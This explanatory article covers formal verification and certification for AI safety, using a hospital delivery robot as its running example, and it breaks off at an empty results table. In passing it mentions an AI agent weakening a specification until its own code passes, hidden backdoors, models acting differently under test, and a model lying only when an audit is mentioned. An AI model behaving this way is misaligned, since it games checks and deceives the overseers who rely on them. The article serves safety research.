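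Someone who did not write the formula should still review it, preferably someone who knows the ward. A nurse might ask whether the robot should slow to 0.5 metres per second for the whole length of a corridor when a porter is walking beside it. Reviewers also need to see every later change, because an AI agent with permission to edit the specification may weaken it until the agent's own code passes.

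### Asking the user the right question

Users can rarely write formulas, but they can often say whether a particular result is what they wanted. Lahiri and his colleagues built a tool called TiCoder that relies on this. Suppose a developer asks for a program that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs that make their outputs differ. It then asks the developer, for example, whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the developer says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep the repeat. The tests that the developer approves can be reused to check later versions.

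Fifteen professional developers tried TiCoder in a controlled study that Lahiri co-authored. They judged AI-generated code correctly 40 per cent of the time without the tool and 84 per cent of the time with it, and reported less mental effort. But the study was small and used benchmark problems with self-contained functions. The study also measured whether developers could recognise correct code for a given task, which is easier than foreseeing everything a hospital will want from a robot.

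Language models can also draft the contracts. Lahiri reports that in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by a language model caught only one bug in eight, though including some that an older automatic tool had missed. Drafted contracts are therefore useful as an extra check. Lahiri also notes that it is unclear what a postcondition should mean for code that responds to events at unpredictable times. Much of the robot's software works this way, since it responds to people, lifts and buttons. For this software, the builder could use the same method with simulated trips, showing nurses two trips on which candidate rules disagree instead of two lists.

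### Guaranteed Safe AI

The speed rule limits what the robot does, but the hospital cares about what happens to patients. To check the effects on patients, a verifier also needs a description of how people move. In Dalrymple and colleagues' Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, the world model provides this description. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in that model.

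Suppose the world model lets a person walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the specification forbids contact while the robot is moving. The verifier would then show that the speed rule is not enough. Suppose a patient walks straight towards a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. When they are 2 metres apart, the robot brakes as hard as it can until it reaches 0.5 metres per second. They collide about 0.9 seconds after braking began, although the robot has obeyed the rule throughout. The robot needs 1.2 seconds and 0.72 metres to stop, and the patient covers 1.8 metres in that time. To stop before contact, the robot must therefore start braking when they are 2.52 metres apart and come to a complete halt.

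The model in this example covers every path the patient could take at that speed or less, instead of predicting which one the patient will take, and the verifier has to check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to inspect. The AI system can remain a black box, because its output takes effect only after the verifier has approved it.

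Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
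| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written logic for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
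| 6 | – | Hand-written logic for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

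They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its motors and a weaker one of the people around it. A proof that the robot meets its hand-written speed rule in an expert-audited model would combine a level 3 model and specification with a level 9 verifier.

### Is testing inadequate?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system that could do serious harm. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even if it doesn't, test results go out of date as conditions change. A million safe miles by a self-driving car are evidence of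 a low accident rate only while other drivers behave as they did during the trial, and they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory.

A world model can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens a proof. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot's trip lasts five minutes and the model describes ten steps a second, so n is 3,000. If ε is one in a million, the proved property holds for the whole trip with probability at least 99.7 per cent. To support a limit of one contact in 100,000 trips, ε would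 have to be at most about one in 300 million.

If the hospital's only evidence for that figure came from watching the robot, it would need about 300,000 trips without an error in the model, or 1,500 days at 200 trips a day. Establishing the limit by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take the same number of trips without contact. The proof therefore saves nothing unless engineers can reuse the model or test parts of it separately, for example by measuring the brakes on a test rig. Dalrymple and colleagues expect reuse to spread the cost over many AI systems. If the hospital replaced its planner, for instance, it could check the new planner's output against the same model of wheels, floors and people. The case against testing is strongest when a system faces attackers or is updated often, and weakest when it rarely changes and works in stable surroundings.

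### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. One proposed application is a machine that refuses to make dangerous DNA. Dickson thinks predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require a physical simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state, and scientists at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain.

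Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, argues that a virus is harmless if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, so it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface. This test would block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't miss a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says this sort of biological modelling is far beyond current science. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, commented under Ammann's post that a biosafety board could compile a list of permitted sequences and the machine could refuse everything else.

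With such a list, the proof doesn't need to include any biology, although the board still has to judge each sequence correctly. The robot's proof likewise needs only a maximum walking speed. Without that limit, the robot would be provably safe only when standing still.

Harm is also difficult to define. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to specify formally that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the recipient. A measurable stand-in may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for it. Ammann answers that many applications need only a list of states to avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots. The hospital robot's builder can define contact, speed and an unlocked drawer, but would struggle to define "frightens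 a confused patient".

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this reply changes the subject. He says advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the approach as feasible, and about general AI when they defend it as important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. His complaint is fair when applied to the more ambitious claims, but weaker against Ammann's narrower aim of securing power grids and software against attack, which would be valuable even if the approach never worked for chatbots.

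The most basic objection is that a proof concerns only the model. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. He adds that a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine is the one described in the proof.

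Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a machine. For errors in the model, she relies on a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection by noting that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

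Part of this dispute is about the word "guaranteed". Dickson says advocates expect physical systems to have failure rates of 0 per cent. Martinez Suñe replied that the paper allows for a limit on the probability of harm, and the levels in the table support him. But such a limit still depends on the model's probabilities, so Dickson's underlying point stands. He would accept rough estimates of failure rates, like those engineers already produce for bridges. For a buyer, the quality of the evidence for the model matters more than what the result is called.

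Dickson also predicted that AI would help prove theorems long before it helped with modelling and specification. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up all three. A British research programme was already preparing to test the proposal on practical problems.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, published its first thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It had three parts. One would build tools for modelling and verification, another would fund machine-learning research to produce AI systems that could use them, and the last would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

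In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part while still choosing a team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that successive frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills without special funding, and thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools instead.

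ARIA later turned the applications part towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned funding call for physical systems. It explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, which made secure software more urgent and disproved its earlier hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the near term, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

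The change moves the programme towards problems where Dickson's objections are weakest, but it doesn't prove him right, because none of these reasons is that world models proved too hard to build. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A firewall's environment consists largely of digital messages, which are far easier to model than patients in a corridor. Robots that work around people appear in the 2026 thesis only in a long list of possible applications.

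Ammann also writes in the thesis that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. One strand of the programme therefore studies how people can write and audit them, and another studies who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its 2026 funding call, open until 1 July, sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

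## Proving properties of a trained neural network

The robot's speed rule protects patients only if the detector finds everyone nearby and doesn't overstate their distance. The detector is a neural network with millions of parameters that no engineer chose individually. It is still a mathematical function, so a verifier can analyze it. The verifier usually checks whether any input in a defined region produces a forbidden output. It may prove that none does, find a counterexample or run out of time.

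For networks that label images, the most common claim is local robustness. Let fⱼ(x) be the network's score for label j on image x, and let x₀ be a particular photograph whose correct label is c. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other label j and every image x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The last condition means no pixel value in x differs from the corresponding value in x₀ by more than ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps in either direction. For a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, that region can contain 5^3,072 different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Testing can't cover them all, and researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for people to notice can make a network give the wrong label.

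### A proof by hand

A very small network shows how the proofs work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification is y ≤ 0.3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU outputs at most 0.2. The second also outputs at most 0.2, so y ≤ 0.4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification. It adds the two maximums, which can't occur together because one requires x₁ to be the larger input and the other requires x₂ to be.

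The verifier can recover this information by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.2. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each case, drops the cases whose bound already satisfies the specification, and splits the others again. Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. In the example, splitting on one ReLU also settled the other, which left two cases instead of four. Practical verifiers rely on dropping most cases early.

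Better bounds close branches sooner. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, which completes the proof without splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so verifiers usually need both linear bounds and splitting.

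### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for networks built from ReLUs, and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. One property is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers a whole range of flight situations, so an engineer learns much more from it than from a proof about one photograph.

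Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows some ReLUs to have inconsistent inputs and outputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when the repairs keep failing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

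Today's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It runs on graphics processors, which can compute bounds for many branches at once. The Greek letters stand for numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds:

- **α** sets the slope of the line below each uncertain ReLU, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the small network, slopes of 1 and 0 give the poor lower bound y ≥ x₁ − x₂ ≥ −0.2, while two equal slopes give y ≥ 0.
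- **β** brings in what the verifier learned from a split. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ cannot be negative, but a bound computed over all the original inputs would still allow −0.2. Subtracting β(x₁ − x₂), with β at least 0, can only lower the quantity, so the minimum of (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂) is also a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it is 0.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and two other verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

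### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
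|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
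| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on the largest network, though some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on 77 of the 200 problems on transformers less than a thousandth of that network's size. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply computed quantities together, and straight lines approximate products less well than they approximate ReLUs.

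The choice of problems also affects the scores. The designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks removed images that a basic verifier could already handle, which lowers the scores. On the other hand, the tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the main track's problems, and without them α,β-CROWN's overall share falls from 94 to 91 per cent. Scores are also hard to compare between years because the set of benchmarks changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track with 16 benchmarks, whereas the 2026 track had 24.

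Trusting a proof also requires trusting the verifier that produced it, and these verifiers make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The winner did so once, on a benchmark whose designers had planted counterexamples that are hard to find. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no wrong answers.

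Scoring can't catch every false proof, however. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a mistake, and ACT's result needs independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require a checkable certificate whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.

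Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so whether an output near a limit stays within it can depend on the software and the processor. A careful builder would therefore prove a slightly stricter bound than necessary, such as y ≤ 0.29 when the limit is 0.3.

### Networks trained to be provable

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds for a small region around each image and penalises the network if they don't rule out a wrong label. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen trained image classifiers in this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. His results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, were:

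| Radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Good networks trained in the ordinary way label more than 95 per cent of these pictures correctly. The standard network trained for a radius of 2/255 mislabels about one unaltered picture in six, and the one trained for 8/255 mislabels more than four in ten. Certified training discourages the network from using fine detail that a small change could fake, but some of that detail helps to tell a cat from a dog.

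At the smaller radius, the wide network's extra size made it more accurate than the standard one but harder to verify. Although the verifier proved fewer of the wide network's answers robust, it also timed out more than twice as often, so the wide network isn't necessarily less robust. If every input that timed out had a correct and robust answer, the wide network would be correct and robust on 74.6 per cent of inputs and the standard one on 72.6 per cent.

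If the same tradeoff applied to the robot's detector, it would be a bad one for the hospital. The robot meets ordinary patients all day and may never meet anyone who tampers with its camera images, so a detector that resisted tampering but missed more patients would probably make the wards less safe.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size and design, but it doesn't provide certainty. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network label them all and returns the most common label. Noisy copies of a slightly changed image are distributed almost the same way as those of the original, so the share of copies that gets each label cannot change much.

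Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into a precise guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p greater than one half. Then the same label wins for every altered image within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

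The system has to estimate p by sampling. If σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, and R is about 0.62. If the change is spread evenly over the image, this R allows each value to change by almost three brightness steps in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only about a tenth of a step in a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

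The guarantee applies to the vote, so the robot would have to use the vote in operation. At ten images a second, it would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to one guarantee in 1,000 may also be wrong, or as many as one every 100 seconds at this rate.

### The robot's person detector

The closest benchmark to the robot's detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, with a time limit averaging five minutes.

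That is encouraging, but the images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and a 1,000 by 600 image has more than 200 times as many pixels. The property also doesn't cover distance, so a detector could keep identifying a patient and still place them a metre too far away. The speed rule allows for an error of only 0.3 metres.

Suppose the builder overcomes these problems and proves local robustness, with a radius of 2/255, for 10,000 photographs of people on the wards. The proofs cover 10,000 small regions, each containing near-copies of one photograph. Then a patient arrives in a type of wheelchair that appears in none of the photographs. Where the dark wheels cover a pale wall, thousands of pixel values differ by 100 steps or more from those in any similar photograph. The new image lies outside every region, so the proofs don't show whether the detector will find this patient. If it misses the patient,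 a verifier might even prove that it also misses them in every near-copy of the image.

Some benchmarks test real-world changes instead of pixel changes. MetaRoom, designed for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of MetaRoom's 100 problems. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which the hospital robot travels in about eight millionths of a second at 1.2 metres per second.

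A more promising approach connects the network to an image generator and verifies the two together. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the network estimates that distance correctly for every generator setting within a small range. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

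The robot's builder could do the same with a generator that draws patients in wheelchairs at various distances and angles. The proof would then cover every image the generator can draw within the chosen range. The builder would still need photographs of real wheelchairs at the hospital to check whether the generated images resemble them.

Verification works much better on networks with few inputs. If the builder replaced the braking code with a small network that takes only the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest person, a verifier could check every combination the robot might meet. Engineers use the same tools on learned safety certificates for controllers, where the region to check is the whole range of states a machine can be in.

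### What researchers can certify about a language model

The robot's planner is a large language model, which these verifiers cannot handle. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues explain in *Lumos* (2025) that the methods don't scale to such models, that their bounds become too loose to be useful, and that companies don't release the parameters of their best models. They also consider some failures inevitable among so many possible prompts, so a claim about every prompt would probably be false. Researchers therefore certify narrower claims. Most of these "certificates" are bounds on a probability, and the statistical ones don't come with a proof that a checker could confirm.

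Lumos is a programming language for describing families of prompts. To test a chatbot over several turns, for example, a programmer can supply a graph that links questions on related subjects. The program picks random paths through the graph, turns each into a conversation and checks the model's responses. A standard statistical method then uses the number that pass to certify, usually with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of the model passing this check on a prompt the program draws at random from this family lies within a calculated interval.

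Suppose the robot's builder writes a program that rewords "bring the insulin to bed 12", and the planner correctly handles all 300 rewordings in a random sample. We can then be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on the program's rewordings is at least 98.8 per cent. The figure doesn't cover requests for linen, or insulin requests worded in a way the program never produces.

This is ordinary testing, but with a precise statement of what the tester sampled. It is more conclusive when a system fails, because failure on one realistic family of prompts is enough to show that the system is unfit for a task. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads both images and text, gave a safe response at most 10 per cent of the time when tested on driving scenes with right turns in the rain.

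A model's responses vary from run to run, so a prompt that produces a harmless response today may produce a harmful one tomorrow. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) considers all possible responses to one fixed prompt and calculates limits on the probability that a response passes a check. Its verifier repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response and calculates the probability of every next token (a word or part of one). A separate program checks each finished response.

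Suppose a nurse asks for the medicine drawer but hasn't approved unlocking it, and the checker rejects any plan that opens it. After some steps, finished plans that pass account for 70 per cent of the probability, finished plans that fail for 6 per cent, and unfinished plans for the other 24 per cent. The chance of an acceptable plan is therefore between 70 and 94 per cent. If further steps divide the 24 per cent into 20 that passes, 1 that fails and 3 still unfinished, the limits tighten to 90 and 93 per cent. These limits have no sampling error and are valid whenever the verifier stops.

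BEAVER certifies that, for one set of model weights, one prompt and one checker, the probability of a passing response lies between the two limits. The guarantee assumes that the model samples tokens from its unmodified probabilities, and it covers responses only up to a maximum length, which was 16 or 32 tokens in the experiments. Each prompt took about two minutes on the two tasks with 32-token responses. Longer responses take more time because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length.

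Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt "safe" if at least 90 per cent of the probability went to passing responses, and "risky" otherwise. The planner in the example would count as safe even though it would open the drawer without approval at least 7 per cent of the time, so a hospital would need a much stricter threshold.

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used 300 prompts for each task. On prompts meant to draw out toxic text, BEAVER certified 279 as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, while a verifier that sampled whole responses certified 34 with the same budget. For Qwen3-4B, the limits were too far apart to classify 104 of the 300. Another test combined both kinds of guarantee by running BEAVER on a random sample from a family of adversarial prompts. It found with 95 per cent confidence that, for each model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in that family had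 more than a 10 per cent chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection.

Proofs about every input exist only for very small language models. A transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and reports the largest has about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes shorter proofs that use knowledge of how such a model finds the largest number. The shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy, though a better understanding of the model gave stronger guarantees. The explanation of the model didn't account for some small errors, which built up through the calculation and are a serious obstacle to extending the method to large models.

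### Why no certificate shows that a model is honest

A proof that a model is honest would have to cover every conversation, but Lumos covers one family of prompts and BEAVER covers one prompt at a time. A model could score perfectly on a family of 10,000 questions and lie only when a user mentions an audit. Adding more families would narrow this gap but never close it, because someone has to think of a situation, such as an audit, before writing prompts that cover it.

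Honesty also lacks a specification. Someone who repeats a false rumour is lying if they know it is false but mistaken if they believe it, even though the words are the same. BEAVER's checker examines only the response, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. That would require a reliable way to determine what a model takes to be true, and nobody has one for large models.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer doesn't solve this. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases in which two such models had drafted code in their reasoning that passed a security check. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

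A builder can still certify particular statements when another system records whether they are true. If the drawer's log shows that nobody opened the drawer on a trip, a checker can reject any response in which the planner tells the nurse it delivered the insulin. BEAVER could then bound the probability of that false report for a given prompt, and Lumos could estimate how often it occurs across many wordings of the nurse's question.

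## Proving that code written by AI is correct

No certificate covers everything the robot's planner might do, but the controller code is an ordinary program, even though an AI agent wrote it. Every line has an exact meaning, so engineers can prove things about the program with the same tools they use on code written by people.

A language model doesn't have to be trustworthy for its code to be proved correct. The model proposes a program and a proof that the program is correct, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the model tries again, usually with the error message. A model that often makes up arguments wastes computing time, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted as long as the checker is sound.

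The idea is older than language models. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked with colleagues in the 2010s on GPUVerify, a tool that looked for a common type of bug in programs for graphics processors. It guessed many facts that might hold in a program's loops, then repeatedly discarded the ones it couldn't prove until it could prove all the remaining ones together. GPUVerify based its guesses on rules that people had written for common patterns, whereas a language model can guess much more freely.

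### Finding the largest sensor reading

Suppose the robot has temperature sensors on its motors and battery, and must stop if the highest reading passes 60 °C. In Dafny, an agent might write this function to find the highest reading:

```
method Largest(r: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |r| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |r| ==> r[i] <= m
  ensures m in r
{
  m := r[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |r|
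    invariant 1 <= k <= |r|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> r[i] <= m
    invariant m in r
  {
    if r[k] > m { m := r[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Here r is the list of readings and |r| is its length. The precondition, after `requires`, is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition, in the two `ensures` lines, is that no reading is larger than m and that m is one of the readings. The code sets m to the first reading, r[0], then goes through the others one at a time, replacing m whenever it finds a larger one. The variable k counts the readings it has covered.

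The list can have any length, so the verifier can't try every case. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that k is between 1 and the length of the list, m is at least as large as each of the first k readings, and m is one of the readings. If the readings are 41, 38, 57 and 44, m is 41 while k is 1 or 2, and 57 once k reaches 3.

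The verifier uses an SMT solver to check three things:

1. The invariant is true when the loop starts. At that point k is 1 and m is the first reading.
2. If the invariant is true before a pass, it is true afterwards. Each pass compares m with the next reading and keeps the larger.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop ends when k equals the length of the list, so "the first k readings" are all the readings.

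Together these cover lists of every length. Dafny also checks that the loop eventually ends and never reads past the end of the list.

Inventing the invariant is the hard part, and a model may propose bad ones. "No reading in the whole list is larger than m" fails the first check, because m starts at 41 and the list contains 57. "m equals the first reading" passes the first check but fails the second. "k never exceeds the length of the list" passes the first two checks but fails the third, because it doesn't mention m. The verifier rejects all of these, and the model can keep guessing until one works.

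### What proofs cost before AI

The seL4 kernel contains 8,700 lines of C. Its developers wrote about 165,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step). That is about 19 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines describing the languages involved and 32,000 lines of proof.

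Donaldson, who reports these figures, worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years and then moved to randomised testing, which found real bugs in systems with millions of lines of code. He identifies four problems of scale that make it hard to use formal methods more widely, and expects AI to help with some more than others.

Donaldson expects AI to help most with the problem of long proofs. A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Changes also take a lot of work, and adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. Donaldson considers the best models of late 2025 much better at this kind of work than earlier ones. He completed a sizeable proof in Lean with one of them, though he had never used Lean before.

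Donaldson is less sure that AI will fundamentally change the limits of automatic verification algorithms. A system's possible states multiply with each component, so ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and a language model can't reduce that number. For programs with unlimited memory, no algorithm can answer every verification question. SMT solvers are also fragile, and renaming a variable can make a working proof time out. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this fragility delayed deployments of one verified system. Donaldson thinks agents could at least take over the tedious job of adjusting solver settings and invariants until a broken proof works again.

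The third problem is that researchers often build verification tools for a small, tidy language, while real software is full of macros, assembly code and unusual build systems. With AI, it takes much less work to build a prototype that handles one company's code, though Donaldson leaves open whether AI will produce good tools that last.

The last difficulty is that few engineers can write proofs, and a small change to the code can break a colleague's proof. Donaldson expects AI to help people learn and to repair proofs after changes. But he also predicts fewer deep experts and many more people who know just enough to be effective. This could cause trouble because a proof checker can't detect that a specification is wrong, so a person still has to.

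Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and EPFL in Switzerland have only recently started Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to test these hopes. They want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a flaw could take the service down or expose one customer's queries to another. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's calculation of the next token is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The team aims to prove that a fast implementation that uses caching and batching computes that function. If the project succeeds, a hospital could be sure that the software running its planner computes the model's function exactly, but the planner could still misread a request.

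### How often AI succeeds

In "vericoding", a model writes a program and its proof from a formal specification. The vericoding benchmark, released in 2025, has more than 12,000 problems in three languages: Dafny, Lean and Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to Rust. Models did worst in Lean, solving 27 per cent of the problems. In Dafny and Verus an SMT solver fills in many of the proof steps, while in Lean the model must supply more of the proof itself. On DafnyBench, an earlier and easier test in which models add missing annotations to finished programs, Claude 3 Opus had already reached 68 per cent.

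Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis, returned to 423 of the benchmark's better-made Lean problems. GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on how Yao used it:

| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
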